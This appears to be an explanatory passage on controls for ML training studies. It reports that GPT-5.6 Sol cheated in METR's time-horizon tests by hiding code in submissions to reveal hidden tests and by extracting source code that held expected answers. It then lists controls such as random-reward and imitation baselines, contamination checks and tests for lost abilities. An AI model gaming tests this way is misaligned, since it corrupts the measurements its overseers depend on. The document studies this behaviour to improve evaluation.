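A test that was not used in training can still give a false result if the model cheats on it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

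GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

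| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same model and the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains the very wide interval. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating.

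METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. It also notes that the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the instructions could change the estimate even if the model's ability stayed the same.

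### Controls for a convincing study

A study needs at least one measure that was not used in training. Zhang's weak code tests overstated how often programs were right, and the score used to train Tian and colleagues' model overstated its gain in medical accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* used a learned model to score each reasoning step, and rewording the policy's answers removed 43% of its gain in reward. An independent measure should also give similar results when answers are reworded. If a model can act on its test environment, researchers should look for cheating and report the result under each way of counting any they find.

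The random-reward experiments show why a study also needs a run with rewards that contain no information, on the same problems and with the same settings. A summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends this as a routine control. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did, so a paper that credited its verifier with the whole gain would greatly overstate the verifier's value. The difference is only a rough measure of what correct rewards taught, because the two runs can improve in different ways. With correct rewards, the model's use of Python rose and then fell as it got better at reasoning in words. The equivalent control for DPO is to pick the chosen answer in each pair at random. In either case, researchers should give the starting model its best prompt and repeat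 the runs, since some improve by chance.

To test whether the comparisons themselves were necessary, which a random-reward run can't show, researchers can fine-tune another copy of the model to imitate only the chosen answers. When Pan and colleagues did this with high-quality chosen answers, imitation did almost as well as DPO. Without this control, a study might have credited DPO with gains that came from good examples. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding control is to imitate the answers that the verifier accepted.

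Testing several model families guards against mistaking a quirk of one model for a general effect. If Shao and colleagues had used only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards would have looked like a useful training method. The models should differ in their pre-training data, since two sizes of Qwen may share the same quirks and the same leaked questions.

At least some of the test questions should be newer than every model's training data, or come from a generator. Researchers who have to use an older benchmark can run Wu and colleagues' truncation test first. A high completion rate is strong evidence of contamination, but a low one doesn't rule it out, because a model may have seen a question in different words.

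Finally, training that improves the target may weaken abilities that nobody rewarded. Lanchantin and colleagues' model, for example, got worse at mathematics after training only on open-ended requests. *Checking the Checkers* also reviews an experiment with an unreliable mathematics verifier, in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, a loss that a test of mathematics alone would not have shown.
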